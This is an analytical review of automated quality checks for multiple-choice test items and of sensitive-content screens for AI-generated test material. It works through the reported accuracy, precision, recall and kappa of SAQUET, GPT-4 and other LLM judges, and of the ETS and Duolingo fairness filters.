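*An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore, Costello and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAQUET, the Scalable Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit, which divides the 19 criteria among three methods.

SAQUET checks eight criteria mainly by searching, counting and sorting. It looks for phrases such as "none of the above", compares the lengths of the options, and checks whether numbers are in order. Even these checks need special cases. Computer code often contains underscores, which look like blanks to fill in, and a question with the options "yes" and "no" is a true-false question with different labels.

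For another five criteria, SAQUET uses language processing to compare words and options. It checks whether any nouns or verbs from the stem reappear in the key. It also turns the options into numbers that represent their meaning, which helps it find distractors too far from the subject to be plausible. To detect unclear wording, it uses measures such as how well formed the question is. These measures only roughly indicate clarity, because "When did he die?" is well formed but unclear if nobody has said who "he" is.

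The software checks the last six criteria using both language processing and GPT-4. These criteria include absolute terms, unfocused stems and more than one correct answer. The developers also tried GPT-4 on unclear wording and implausible distractors, but it flagged flaws so readily that they went back to other methods.

### One item, checked

One of the test items, written by a chemistry student, has the stem "What is protons?" and the key "positively charged particles". One distractor, "negatively charged subatomic particles", is reasonable. The other two are "sum the number of protons and neutrons" and "he discovered the charge of electron".

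The item should pass the text-pattern checks because it has no negative, blank or "all of the above", and the key is the shortest option.

Language processing should find more flaws. Two of the distractors don't fit the stem grammatically, which is a grammatical cue. They are also implausible, since one is an instruction and the other is about a person. Only two of the four options name a kind of particle, so a test taker can rule out the other two by logic. GPT-4 should then confirm that only one option is correct.

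Moore and colleagues count the same three flaws, but SAQUET doesn't find them reliably. Of the 50 chemistry items, human raters flagged nine for implausible distractors and SAQUET flagged eight, but the published scores imply that only two items were on both lists.

Even so, SAQUET checks for the right kinds of fault, which older automatic measures do not. The proton item scored acceptably on all five of the older measures the researchers tried, including how predictable the wording was and whether GPT-4 could answer the question. Healthcare items with two or more flaws scored better than those with fewer on four of the five measures.

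### Why 94% accuracy is misleading

Moore and colleagues tested SAQUET on 271 items in chemistry, statistics, computer science, the humanities and healthcare. Experts had already labelled the items, although the researchers corrected some labels. With 19 criteria per item, SAQUET made 5,149 decisions and matched the experts on 94.13% of them.

But the experts had found only 356 flaws, so a program that never flags anything would be right 4,793 times out of 5,149, or 93.09% of the time, as Moore and Diana point out. SAQUET made only 54 more correct decisions than such a program would.

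The published totals are enough to work out where SAQUET was right and wrong:

| | Experts found the flaw | Experts did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAQUET flagged it | 265 | 211 | 476 |
| SAQUET did not | 91 | 4,582 | 4,673 |
| Total | 356 | 4,793 | 5,149 |

Four measures describe this table better than accuracy does.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 265 / 476, or 56%.

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real flaws that the program finds: 265 / 356, or 74%.

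*F1* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.64. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high, and a program that never flags anything scores 0.

*Kappa*, which Schoener used to compare reviewers with statistics, corrects the observed agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If SAQUET had placed its 476 flags at random, it would still have agreed with the experts on about 85% of the decisions, because most of the answers are "no flaw". So κ = (0.9413 − 0.8512) / (1 − 0.8512) = 0.61. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

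Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If SAQUET made errors at the same rates on a bank with half as many flaws, its precision would fall from 56% to about 38%. If a program is tested on badly written items and then used by a careful item writer, a larger share of its flags will therefore be false alarms than in the test.

SAQUET made all 19 decisions correctly for only 103 of the 271 items (38%), which is about what one should expect because small error rates add up. If errors fell at random, 94.13% accuracy on each decision would leave about 32% of the items without an error.

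For many purposes, it is enough to know whether an item is unacceptable, which the researchers define as having at least two flaws. The experts judged 103 items unacceptable. SAQUET classified 148 as unacceptable, including 92 of those 103, so it missed 11 unacceptable items and rejected 56 acceptable ones. Moore and colleagues prefer a strict program because they think a false alarm does less harm than a missed flaw. That is reasonable if a person reviews each rejected item, but a developer who simply deleted them would lose a third of the acceptable items.

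### Fixed rules against GPT-4

SAQUET grew out of an earlier comparison of two ways to apply the checklist. In *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods*, Moore, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used both on 200 items written by students in chemistry, biochemistry, statistics and a course on collaboration. The first was a program with fixed rules for each criterion, which used GPT-4 only to look for a second correct answer. In the second, they gave GPT-4 an item and one criterion at a time and asked whether the item satisfied the criterion.

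Two experts had found 323 flaws in the items. The precision and recall figures below follow from the published totals.

| Method | Flags | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Items with all 19 decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 418 | 90.9% | 47% | 61% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 839 | 78.9% | 21% | 56% | 12% |
| Never flagging anything | 0 | 91.5% | None | 0% | 20% |

Both methods were less accurate than reporting no flaws in any item. Doing that would also have judged more items correctly on every rule, because the experts found no flaws in 39 of the 200. The fixed rules detected about 61% of the flaws. According to the abstract, they "correctly detected 91% of the flaws", but that figure is their accuracy over all 3,800 decisions.

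GPT-4 found up to 13 flaws in a single item, while the experts never found more than six. Moore and colleagues suspect that it sometimes counted one fault under several similar criteria, such as unfocused stem and gratuitous information. Ambiguous wording in the question GPT-4 had to answer may also have contributed. An item that "satisfies" a criterion about vague terms could either contain or avoid them, so a person had to read GPT-4's explanations to work out what each "yes" or "no" meant.

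GPT-4 was better than the fixed rules at finding items with "all of the above", although the researchers write that the fixed rules did better on everything. GPT-4 found six of the eight such items, while the fixed rules found only one. A phrase search can miss wording that isn't on its list, such as when a student misspells a word or adds an extra one. SAQUET fixed most of this and raised the F1 score on chemistry items from 0.30 to 0.59. But its chemistry and statistics items came from the 2023 set, which the developers already knew, so those scores may be slightly too high.

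### Easy and hard criteria

SAQUET's results vary widely across the 19 criteria, which an average doesn't show. This table gives its results on eleven of them. The F1 column shows the lowest and highest scores among the five subjects, excluding subjects where the experts did not find the flaw and the researchers calculated no score.

| Criterion | Main method | Experts' flags | SAQUET's flags | F1 |
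|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank in mid-sentence | Text | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| "None of the above" | Text | 13 | 12 | 0.91–1.00 |
| "All of the above" | Text | 6 | 7 | 0.80–1.00 |
| Longest option correct | Text | 59 | 65 | 0.60–1.00 |
| Negative stem | Text | 23 | 30 | 0.00–0.91 |
| Absolute term | LLM judge | 25 | 21 | 0.00–0.89 |
| Implausible distractor | Language processing | 31 | 39 | 0.00–0.86 |
| Convergence | LLM judge | 19 | 25 | 0.00–0.63 |
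| Unclear wording | Language processing | 40 | 53 | 0.00–0.58 |
| Gratuitous information | LLM judge | 3 | 12 | 0.00–0.50 |
| More than one correct | LLM judge | 12 | 64 | 0.00–0.46 |

Many of these scores rest on very few items. The perfect score for blanks comes from six items, two in each of three subjects. The zero for negative stems comes from the humanities, where the experts found none and SAQUET flagged one. Six of the 19 criteria have fewer than ten flawed items in the whole set. So the table is good evidence that SAQUET can find "none of the above", but much weaker evidence of how well it finds gratuitous information.

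Some of the variation comes from the experts, who used two definitions of a long key. In chemistry and statistics, they flagged the key only if the next-longest option was less than 80% of its length. In the other subjects, they flagged it if it was even one character longer than the next-longest option. SAQUET scored 0.60 and 0.77 under the first definition and at least 0.96 under the second. This difference probably reflects the definitions more than the subjects.

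The two common problems that are hardest for software to detect, unclear wording and more than one correct answer, seem to be hard for different reasons. In the 2023 study, the experts' agreement on unclear wording was among the lowest for any criterion (kappa 0.66), and a program can't consistently match people who disagree with one another. The experts flagged 40 items as unclear and SAQUET flagged 53, with about 19 flagged by both.

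But the 2023 experts agreed perfectly about which items had more than one correct answer. SAQUET did badly on this criterion because GPT-4 often couldn't work out the answer. Only about ten of its 64 flags here were right, and the rest made up about a quarter of all its false alarms.

A newer model that answers more items correctly should do much better here. I don't expect the same improvement on unclear wording, because checking for it still requires a definition that people can agree on, even with a better model.

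### Correct uses of "always" and "not"

The rule against absolute words such as "always" exists because they usually mark a false option. A program can find these words with a text search, but if it flags every one, it will raise false alarms, especially in mathematics. For example, "The angles of a flat triangle always add up to 180 degrees" is true, and in a probability question "impossible" may be the technical term for an event that cannot happen.

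This is why SAQUET has GPT-4 consider the context of absolute terms. The 2023 rules flagged 37 items for these terms, while the experts flagged 15. On a mostly different set of items, SAQUET flagged 21 and the experts flagged 25. Fewer flags are not necessarily more accurate. In computer science, only three of SAQUET's six flags matched the experts' nine.

Software can wrongly flag questions that contain negatives. "Why does ice not sink in water?" contains "not", but it doesn't ask pupils to find a false statement, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. A program that analysed grammar better could avoid flagging it.

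The second kind of problem would remain even if the program made no mistakes. A nurse has to know which drugs not to give a patient with asthma, and a negative stem may be the most natural way to ask. The checklist makes no exception for such stems, so a program that flags one is correctly applying a flawed criterion.

Moore and Diana recommend recording an item's format and intended learners before applying the checklist, and letting the program return "not applicable" or "uncertain". For example, having several correct options is a flaw in an ordinary multiple-choice item, but not in one that tells people to select all that apply.

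### LLM judges in medical education

Most of the newer tests of automated checking drop the fixed rules and give a language model the guidelines. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* (Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 on 85 items from a Turkish medical school. Each model checked every item three times for thirteen flaws from the NBME guide. The study then compared the model's most frequent answer with the majority view of three experts.

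| Flaw | Experts' flags | Claude's flags (kappa) | Gemini's flags (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative stem | 28 | 32 (0.90) | 32 (0.90) |
| Absolute term | 4 | 6 (0.58) | 5 (0.41) |
| Options that cover every possibility | 14 | 0 (not calculated) | 3 (0.19) |
| Conspicuous correct answer | 14 | 7 (0.09) | 14 (0.06) |
| Structurally inconsistent options | 8 | 4 (−0.07) | 1 (−0.02) |

The kappas for negative stems imply that Claude and Gemini each found all 28 and flagged four more. Llama flagged only three.

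Gemini and the experts each flagged 14 items for a conspicuous correct answer, but they had only three items in common (kappa = 0.06). To find this flaw, a judge has to imagine what would stand out to someone who doesn't know the answer, which may be difficult for a model that can already answer the question.

Claude and Gemini look better when judged only on whether they can tell that an item has a flaw. They flagged 86% and 88% of the 50 items that the experts considered flawed, and about four in five of their flags were right. However, 28 of those 50 items had a negative stem, which a simple search would catch. Of the other 22, Claude flagged 15 and Gemini 16, though not necessarily for the right flaw.

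The experts are an imperfect standard too. Their agreement with one another was good on negative stems (0.75) but low on absolute terms (0.28). All three gave the same rating to only one of the 85 items when judging how well each matched its learning objective. The models also matched the experts poorly on this question, but the experts' ratings were so inconsistent that it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch came from the models.

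*Artificial Intelligence Meets Item Analysis (AI meets IA)* (Sabqat, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 test of the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. The researchers gave it one flawed example from each of 13 categories in the NBME guide, and it identified four of the flaws. When they pasted the relevant guidelines into the conversation and tried the same examples again, it identified five.

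| Result | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found both times | Inconsistent numbers, "none of the above", grammatical cues, absolute terms |
| Found only with the guidelines | Vague terms |
| Missed both times | Long options, nonparallel options, complicated stem, negative stem, exhaustive options, conspicuous key, word repetition, convergence |

The scoring was generous, since ChatGPT received credit for finding vague terms even though it called them "absolute terms". After several explanations of exhaustive options, it also began to report that flaw in items that didn't have it. The study included no sound items, so it can't show how often such false reports would occur in an ordinary test. It also had only 13 items, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the guidelines.

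**Content faults.** Moore and Diana also describe a dental study by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which two experts found 44 flaws in 43 generated items. GPT-4 detected 12 of those flaws (27%).

| Flaw | Detected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Duplicate item | 7 of 7 |
| Flawed distractor | 3 of 8 |
| Wrong or missing answer | 1 of 6 |
| Off-topic item | 1 of 23 |

Without the duplicates, GPT-4 found only 5 of 37 flaws. Every item was defective, as in Sabqat and colleagues' study, so the results don't show how many sound items GPT-4 would have flagged.

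These results probably understate how well current models perform. The newest models in the three studies date from 2025, and models from late 2026 are much better at answering questions. That should help them detect wrong answers, but not necessarily off-topic items if they have no information about what the course covers.

### Using the models' own answers

Another way to find faulty items is to have models answer them. Gérard and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini clinical pharmacology examinations and treated an item as suspect if both models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. When two capable models independently give an answer other than the key, the key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous.

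Aydin and colleagues report that this signal had a specificity of 92.9%, meaning that it did not flag 92.9% of sound items. They don't mention its recall, which Moore and Diana give as 35.3%. The figures fit 87 cases, of which 17 were faulty. The signal flagged 11 cases, six of which were faulty, so it missed the other 11 faulty ones.

That makes it a useful supplement to ordinary review. Reading 11 items to find six faults is a good use of experts' time, but they would still have to read the other 76 to find the rest.

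Some of the same researchers tried a different signal in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models* (Lombardi, Destere and colleagues, 2026). They gave 264 examination questions from a French medical school to four chatbots. They tagged a question as ambiguous if at least two chatbots answered it incorrectly and their wrong answers differed.

Lombardi and colleagues argue almost the opposite of the earlier idea. They say that models that make the same mistake probably share a misconception, whereas different mistakes suggest that the question can be read in several ways. Both arguments are plausible. Models should agree on another answer if the key is wrong and give scattered answers if the stem is confusing, so the two signals may detect different faults.

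However, the new tag was applied to at least 171 of the 264 questions, or 65%. Many of the questions could have several correct options, which gives a model many ways to be wrong. The chatbots also scored only about as well as the students. The study didn't compare the tags with an independent expert review, so it can't show whether the tagged questions were ambiguous or just difficult.

### Predicting whether experts will accept an item

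A program can try to predict experts' overall verdict on an item instead of looking for named flaws. For *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment*, Afrin, Ha and colleagues (2025) asked ten physicians with long experience writing test items to rate 512 drafts by GPT-4. Two physicians judged whether each draft was a helpful starting point, meaning it needed only minor changes.

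The physicians often disagreed. The most lenient called 89% of the drafts helpful and the strictest 47%, and the overall kappa was 0.22. One reason is that the number of edits is a poor guide to effort. The physicians pointed out that a single change can take more work than several superficial ones.

The researchers counted a draft as unhelpful if either physician rejected it. Always guessing "helpful" would then be right 54.7% of the time. The best trained model scored 60.4%, and GPT-4 as a judge scored 58.6%. On the 348 drafts where the physicians agreed, always guessing "helpful" scored 80.5%, and GPT-4 scored 81.5% at best. Adding a list of criteria to GPT-4's instructions lowered its score to 79.2%.

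GPT-4's explanations suggest why it did so badly. In one draft, the patient's history pointed to acute kidney injury, but the key was about blood and protein in the urine, which may not occur in that condition. A physician objected that the draft lacked focus and didn't fit its answer. GPT-4 called the stem clear and suggested rewording "and/or" in the key. It had written the drafts it was judging, which may have made it more likely to rate them as clear.

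People can agree much better on narrower questions. In *Quality Assessment Through Learning Engineering*, Christhilf, Huynh and colleagues divided quality into seven categories and described each score in detail. For example, a difference of 12 characters between the key and the distractors counts as clearly visible. Two raters scored 200 generated items and, after discussing their scores, reached kappas of at least 0.79 in every category. Independent raters would probably agree less. The team is considering automating the scoring.

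Verdicts on items can also come from a testing programme's records. Maeda and Lu studied 52,759 state test items and trained a model to predict which ones developers had permanently rejected. Most of the items had also been field-tested, so these decisions reflect more than the opinions of two people.

The researchers first asked a very small language model to accept or reject each item without training on past decisions. Its F1 score was 0.23, and it was less accurate than accepting every item would have been. A DeBERTa model trained on the items' wording reached 0.59. Although the small model judged items poorly, adding its two-sentence critique of each item raised the DeBERTa model's score to 0.64. The score was higher in mathematics (0.73) than in English (0.51), perhaps because the researchers had left out the reading passages.

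Users can choose how cautious such a model is. Suppose a developer has 1,000 drafts, 340 of which should be rejected, and the model performs as it did in the study.

| Setting | Bad drafts removed | Good drafts removed | Drafts left | Share of those that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if the estimated probability is at least 50% | 218 | 125 | 657 | 19% |
| Reject if it is at least 25% | 306 | 383 | 311 | 11% |

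The stricter setting rejects more than half of the good drafts. Maeda and Lu think this may be worthwhile for generated items, which are easy to replace. But they trained and tested the model on the programme's existing bank, so its error rates on newly generated items could be quite different.

A predicted rejection is also less useful to a writer than a named flaw, because it doesn't show what to fix. The model tended to reject harder items. It wasn't given the answer keys, so it couldn't check whether they were correct. It was especially weak on fairness, catching only 27% of the items that developers had rejected over bias, sensitivity or accessibility.

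## How generated items are screened for sensitive content

Companies that build language models train them to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid slurs and stereotypes. This training removes little of what fairness reviewers reject, because most of that material is harmless outside a test. A mention of a concert tour or a hospital stay is fine in a chatbot's reply, but in an English test it may favour people who follow pop music or distract someone whose father is ill.

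Both examples come from *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024), the ETS study that began research on this problem. In the first, test takers have to recognise "Yes—I love Taylor Swift!" as a sensible reply to a question about going to an Eras Tour show. Even a native speaker who didn't know whose tour it was could get this wrong. In the paper's revised version, the question is about "the music concert" and the reply is that it was a great performance. In the second example, one speaker asks whether the other has heard that Luis is in hospital, and the other mentions a bad case of Covid-19. Anyone who knows English can follow this exchange, but some people will find it hard to concentrate afterwards.

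A *sensitive-content screen* is an automatic filter that flags such texts, usually before people review them. Stowe and colleagues built several and compared them.

### The 601 rejected texts

ETS used GPT models to write material for a large English proficiency test, and its content experts rejected some of it. The researchers collected 601 of the rejected texts, because accepted ones might appear in a real test and couldn't be published. Experts then marked the texts that had a fairness problem and sorted the problems into two kinds. Some texts required knowledge or skills the test wasn't meant to measure, and others were likely to cause strong emotions. These match the first two of the three barriers in the ETS guidelines.

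| Item type | Texts | With a fairness problem | Emotion | Knowledge or skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a text aloud | 304 | 55 | 39 | 24 |
| Talks | 91 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Text completion | 84 | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| Answer questions from information provided | 56 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Conversations | 41 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Reply to a written request | 25 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 601 | 118 | 74 | 57 |

Thirteen texts had both kinds of problem. The experts labelled only the main text of each item, not its questions or options.

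About 20% of the texts had a fairness problem, but the set contains only texts that experts had rejected, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 writes unfair texts. For the same reason, the study did not test whether the screens can separate unfair texts from good ones, which a screen in actual use has to do. It tested only whether they can separate unfair texts from texts rejected for other reasons.

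The researchers used 48 texts (the *validation set*) to choose the settings for each screen and another 48 for the final test. Half of the texts in each set had a fairness problem. They also ran a second test on 66 texts from the last two item types in the table, which they had kept out of all earlier work. Of those 66 texts, 15 had a fairness problem.

### Trained classifiers and topic filters

The first kind of screen was a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the labelled texts. The best of the four they tried was DeBERTa, the model that Maeda and Lu used to predict DIF. On the validation set, it found 15 of the 24 unfair texts and flagged no fair ones, for an F1 score of 0.77. The score fell to 0.58 on new texts of the same types, so the validation result was partly luck or overfitting.

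The second kind filtered texts by topic. Software grouped the training texts into clusters by meaning and described each cluster by its most important words. The researchers read the descriptions and decided which topics to ban. The software then matched each new text to the nearest cluster and flagged it if that cluster's topic was banned. This filter had an F1 of 0.58 on the validation set. When the researchers built the clusters from the ETS fairness guidelines instead of the training texts, the filter found only one of the 24 unfair texts.

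Topic filters handle items like the one about the Eras Tour poorly. The unfair and repaired versions are both about going to a concert, so a filter that works only by topic will probably treat them the same way, either missing the unfair one or wrongly flagging the repaired one.

### Prompts from guidelines and prompts from rejected texts

For the third kind of screen, the researchers gave GPT-4 a text and a set of written rules, and asked it to answer "True" if the text broke the rules and "False" if it didn't. They wrote five sets of rules, whose lengths are measured in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

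| Rules | Length | Unfair texts found, of 24 | F1 on the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, short | 53 tokens | 0 | 0.00 |
| Generic, long | 191 tokens | 0 | 0.00 |
| From the guidelines, short | 197 tokens | 6 | 0.36 |
| From the guidelines, long | 1,081 tokens | 1 | 0.08 |
| From the rejected texts | 142 tokens | 14 | 0.70 |

The short generic prompt includes an instruction to look for bias and toxicity, but it also rules out special skills, culture and negative emotion. It therefore mentions both kinds of problem in the data, yet GPT-4 found no instances of either. The model seems to have applied an ordinary standard for what counts as negative or specialised, under which a cruise or a health inspection is acceptable.

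The short guideline prompt has eight rules, which exclude celebrities, brand names, local holidays, religion and specialised knowledge, among other things. The prompt based on rejected texts is more concrete and bans topics such as golf, cruises, car accidents, health codes, weight loss, housing shortages, Fahrenheit temperatures and fake news. The researchers wrote it after seeing which topics the experts had objected to, so it reflects how those experts applied the guidelines to this test.

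More surprisingly, the longest prompt was nearly useless. The researchers had used GPT-4 to help summarise all the ETS guidelines for it. Much of the summary explains what fairness means, for example that a score gap doesn't prove bias, which is no help in judging a paragraph about a gym. It also mentions the list of topics to avoid, but includes only abduction, abortion and drug use from the more than forty that ETS lists. The failure may therefore be due more to this summary than to long guidelines in general. Models from late 2026 are also much better than GPT-4 at following long instructions, so this test in particular needs repeating.

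### Examples and self-correcting prompts

The researchers tried two ways of improving the prompts. The first was to add three or five examples each of fair and unfair texts, with a short explanation of why each was acceptable or not.

The second was to have GPT-4 rewrite the prompt whenever it made a mistake:

1. Run the current prompt on a labelled training text.
2. If the answer is right, go on to the next text.
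3. If GPT-4 missed a problem, tell it so and ask it to add or change a restriction.
4. If GPT-4 raised a false alarm, ask it to remove or relax a restriction.
5. Stop when every answer is right or the answers no longer change, then repeat with a new batch of texts.

In one run, GPT-4 added a rule to the short generic prompt against assuming that test takers are at a certain stage of life, with retirement planning as the example. GPT-4 tended to add new sentences when asked to be stricter and qualifications when asked to be more lenient, so after many rounds the prompts became long and contradictory. Stowe and colleagues recommend stopping after six to twenty texts.

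| F1 on the validation set | Prompt alone | With examples | With self-correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, short | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| From the guidelines, short | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| From the rejected texts | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The guideline prompt with a few examples did as well as the prompt the researchers wrote from the rejected texts. This is probably the most useful result for a small test developer, who may not have hundreds of rejected texts but can usually find six. Self-correction helped less and takes more work.

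### Results on new texts

The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall in the study's full results.

| Screen | Familiar types: found, of 24 | False alarms, of 24 | F1 | New types: found, of 15 | False alarms, of 51 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Topics from the rejected texts | 7 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Short guideline prompt | 5 | 3 | 0.31 | 4 | 4 | 0.35 |
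| Prompt from the rejected texts | 13 | 5 | 0.62 | 7 | 8 | 0.47 |
| The same, with examples | 16 | 4 | 0.73 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, with examples and self-correction | 17 | 3 | 0.77 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |

The screen that did best on familiar item types found 71% of the unfair texts among them, but only 13% among the new types. The experts had applied the same fairness guidelines to both. The screen had apparently learned the fairness problems typical of talks and short announcements, and that didn't help it find the problems in conversations and emails.

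Some of these results are reported inconsistently in the study. The best score on familiar types is 0.79 in the abstract, not 0.77. In the main text, the best score on new types is 0.46, for the generic prompt with examples and self-correction, but in the full results that screen scores 0.13. The general conclusion holds either way, since no screen seems to have found more than seven of the 15 unfair texts in the new item types. With so few texts, though, the ranking of the screens on new types could easily change if the study were repeated.

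Recall also depended on the kind of problem. These figures combine both tests.

| Screen | Knowledge or skill | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8% | 75% |
| Topics from the rejected texts | 26% | 59% |
| Short guideline prompt | 29% | 9% |
| Prompt from the rejected texts | 47% | 50% |
| The same, with examples and self-correction | 24% | 59% |

According to the study's text, DeBERTa found 75% of the *knowledge* problems, but this must be a slip, because the table gives that figure for emotional problems and two of the other trained models show the same pattern. Even the table is only a rough guide. DeBERTa found just 12 unfair texts in the two tests, so it could have found 75% of the emotional ones only if there were at most 16, fewer than the full set would suggest.

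Most of the screens detect emotional problems more easily than knowledge problems, probably because disease and accidents have a recognisable vocabulary. To detect a knowledge problem, a screen has to estimate what a test taker in another country is unlikely to know, and almost any proper name or hobby could qualify. A language model trained on text about nearly every subject may be bad at estimating this, much as a model that can answer an item correctly has trouble predicting which option would stand out to a guesser.

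Stowe and colleagues released their data, so developers can easily test newer models on it. Good scores would call for some caution, since the texts and labels may have been in a model's training data. Even a better model would need to be given each testing programme's rules, because it can't work out from general knowledge that one programme rejects cruises as a topic while another accepts them.

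### Missed problems and false alarms

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 texts of a familiar type, 100 of them unfair, and deletes the ones a screen flags. If the screens make errors at the same rates as in the ETS test, the results will be roughly as follows.

| Screen | Unfair texts deleted | Unfair texts left | Fair texts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| Prompt from rejected texts, with examples and self-correction | 71 | 29 | 113 |

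In the study, 85% of the second screen's flags were correct. Only 39% would be correct here, because a tenth of the texts are unfair instead of half. DeBERTa looks safer, but it was tested on only 24 fair texts, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The 29 unfair texts that remain are the more serious problem. If a reviewer catches them, they take a few minutes each. But a reviewer who believes the software has already removed the sensitive material may read less carefully, and the screen could make the final test worse. Stowe and colleagues therefore suggest favouring recall over precision, and they insist that a person should still review everything that goes into a test. NCIEA (2026), the US organisation also known as the Center for Assessment, likewise says that generated items in large-scale tests require rigorous expert review.

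Deleting fair texts matters mainly because of which texts are lost, since a model can replace all 113 cheaply in minutes. The short guideline prompt forbids any mention of religion, though ETS would allow a passage on Japan to name the country's main religions. The prompt based on rejected texts forbids "anything difficult or challenging", which, taken literally, excludes most stories worth reading. A screen that flags every mention of a wheelchair because some of the rejected texts were about accidents would also make it harder to meet ETS's goals for including people with disabilities. An overly strict human reviewer does similar damage, but a screen repeats the same mistake on every text the developer generates.

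Developers can limit this damage by passing flagged texts to reviewers instead of deleting them. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) proposes storing bias flags and fairness notes with each generated item, so that software and people can check it. Developers could also use these records to count how often reviewers overrule the screen. However, the screen would save little time, because reviewers would still read everything.

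### Keyword lists and new events

The simplest screen is a list of banned words. It takes little compute, its results are predictable, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. But it ignores context, so it treats the word "shot" the same way in a sentence about a photographer as in one about a gunman. A list works best if it contains only words that no test item could need, with everything else left to a method that considers context.

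Word lists go out of date. One from 2019 would not have included "Covid-19", the most distressing detail in the conversation about Luis. Names can also take on new associations. Until August 2005, "Katrina called to say she would be late" was an ordinary sentence in an English test. After Hurricane Katrina, a developer in New Orleans might reasonably have preferred another name. Following the advice from ETS to search existing items after a disaster therefore means adding the new words to the screen and rerunning it on items that passed the old version.

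The other screens also need updating, and some are harder to update than a list. A trained classifier such as DeBERTa needs new labelled texts, which won't exist in the week after an earthquake. A prompt needs only another sentence, but that sentence can change the model's decisions about unrelated texts, so it is sensible to rerun the prompt on a fixed set of labelled texts after each change.

Old entries also need review. The ETS researchers' prompt bans "potentially dangerous technology like viruses or artificial intelligence". That may have reasonably summarized the experts' objections at the time, but it would now exclude a tool many test takers use for homework.

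### The screen at Duolingo

The Duolingo English Test, which people take online mainly to apply to universities, uses screens in its regular production of items. Duolingo (2025) describes the process in the test's technical manual:

1. Language models check each generated item for wording that may be biased or discriminatory.
2. A separate filter looks for words and phrases that would be unacceptable in any context, such as terms for specific acts of violence.
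3. Subject experts check the language and the facts, and edit the item if necessary.
4. Two or three trained reviewers judge whether the item is fair. They look for specialised knowledge and for offensive or distracting content, much the same two categories as in the ETS study.
5. Staff edit or discard the items that the reviewers flag.

Duolingo also uses the reviewers' ratings to improve the automatic filters. It checks the reviewers by mixing training items into their work and giving them feedback on the results.

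This design avoids some of the problems above because the word list is restricted to terms that are never acceptable, and people see everything that passes the filters. But Duolingo's description includes no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters catch most of the unfair items or only the most obvious ones. According to the manual, the filters are meant to catch "obvious issues", which suggests that Duolingo's expectations for them are modest.

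*Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) adds that the fairness guidelines expand on Michael Zieky's, and that test developers revise them through regular discussions. Reviewers' findings are also used to revise the prompts that generate the items. A recurring fault, such as items about luxury cruises, is better fixed in the prompts than in the filter, because items that are never generated don't need screening. Duolingo also asks test takers what they would like to read about. Their answers could show which subjects bore people, but seem less likely to show which ones put them at a disadvantage.

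After people have taken the test, Duolingo checks items for DIF and sends suspicious ones back to the fairness reviewers. Its researchers have compared items written by people with items written by AI, after human reviewers had checked both for fairness. The two kinds showed similar amounts of DIF overall but differed for some groups of test takers. This is mildly reassuring about generated items that have passed review, but it doesn't show how many unfair items the model originally wrote or how many an automatic screen would have caught.

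Reviewers found nothing to object to in some of the items with DIF. At a 2025 conference, Duolingo researchers described a writing prompt about academic preferences that favoured Chinese test takers, and said they would not have flagged it. They also found that reviewers could detect DIF between men and women more easily than DIF between nationalities. A filter trained on reviewers' ratings will probably miss similar items, because the reviewers did not label them. Adding items with known DIF to the training data might help, but only where the wording caused the difference. Duolingo also checks whether items with images work differently on different screen sizes, which no filter could predict from the text.

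The labels also depend on who does the labelling. *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 36,400 safety ratings of conversations with AI and found detection rates of 39.1% for Asian moderators and 28.7% for White moderators. In its simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten people gave more reliable ratings than smaller teams from a single background. Size alone would probably have made the larger teams more reliable, and the ratings were of chatbot conversations, not test items. Still, the ten-point difference in detection rates is big enough that a developer should know who labelled the training data before trusting a screen.

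### Rules for the screen itself

An AI screen can itself be unfair, for instance if it flags harmless texts about one country more often than those about another. The 2022 edition of the ETS fairness guidelines was the first to include a section on AI algorithms, with separate guidelines for developing and using the organisation's AI systems. The document lists algorithms among the products it covers, alongside tests and photographs. A sensitive-content screen at ETS would presumably have to follow the AI guidelines as well as help enforce the others.

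Duolingo first published its own standards for AI in 2023. The current version, *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025), includes goals to evaluate and document bias in generated items, in the algorithms and in human experts' ratings of test takers' speaking and writing. It also calls for a record of the experts' demographic backgrounds. The goals have no numerical targets, so a screen that missed half of the unfair items could still meet them if Duolingo measured and recorded the failure. According to the document, the company's internal processes may also differ from the standards at any given time.

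## Automatic revision and the human reviewer

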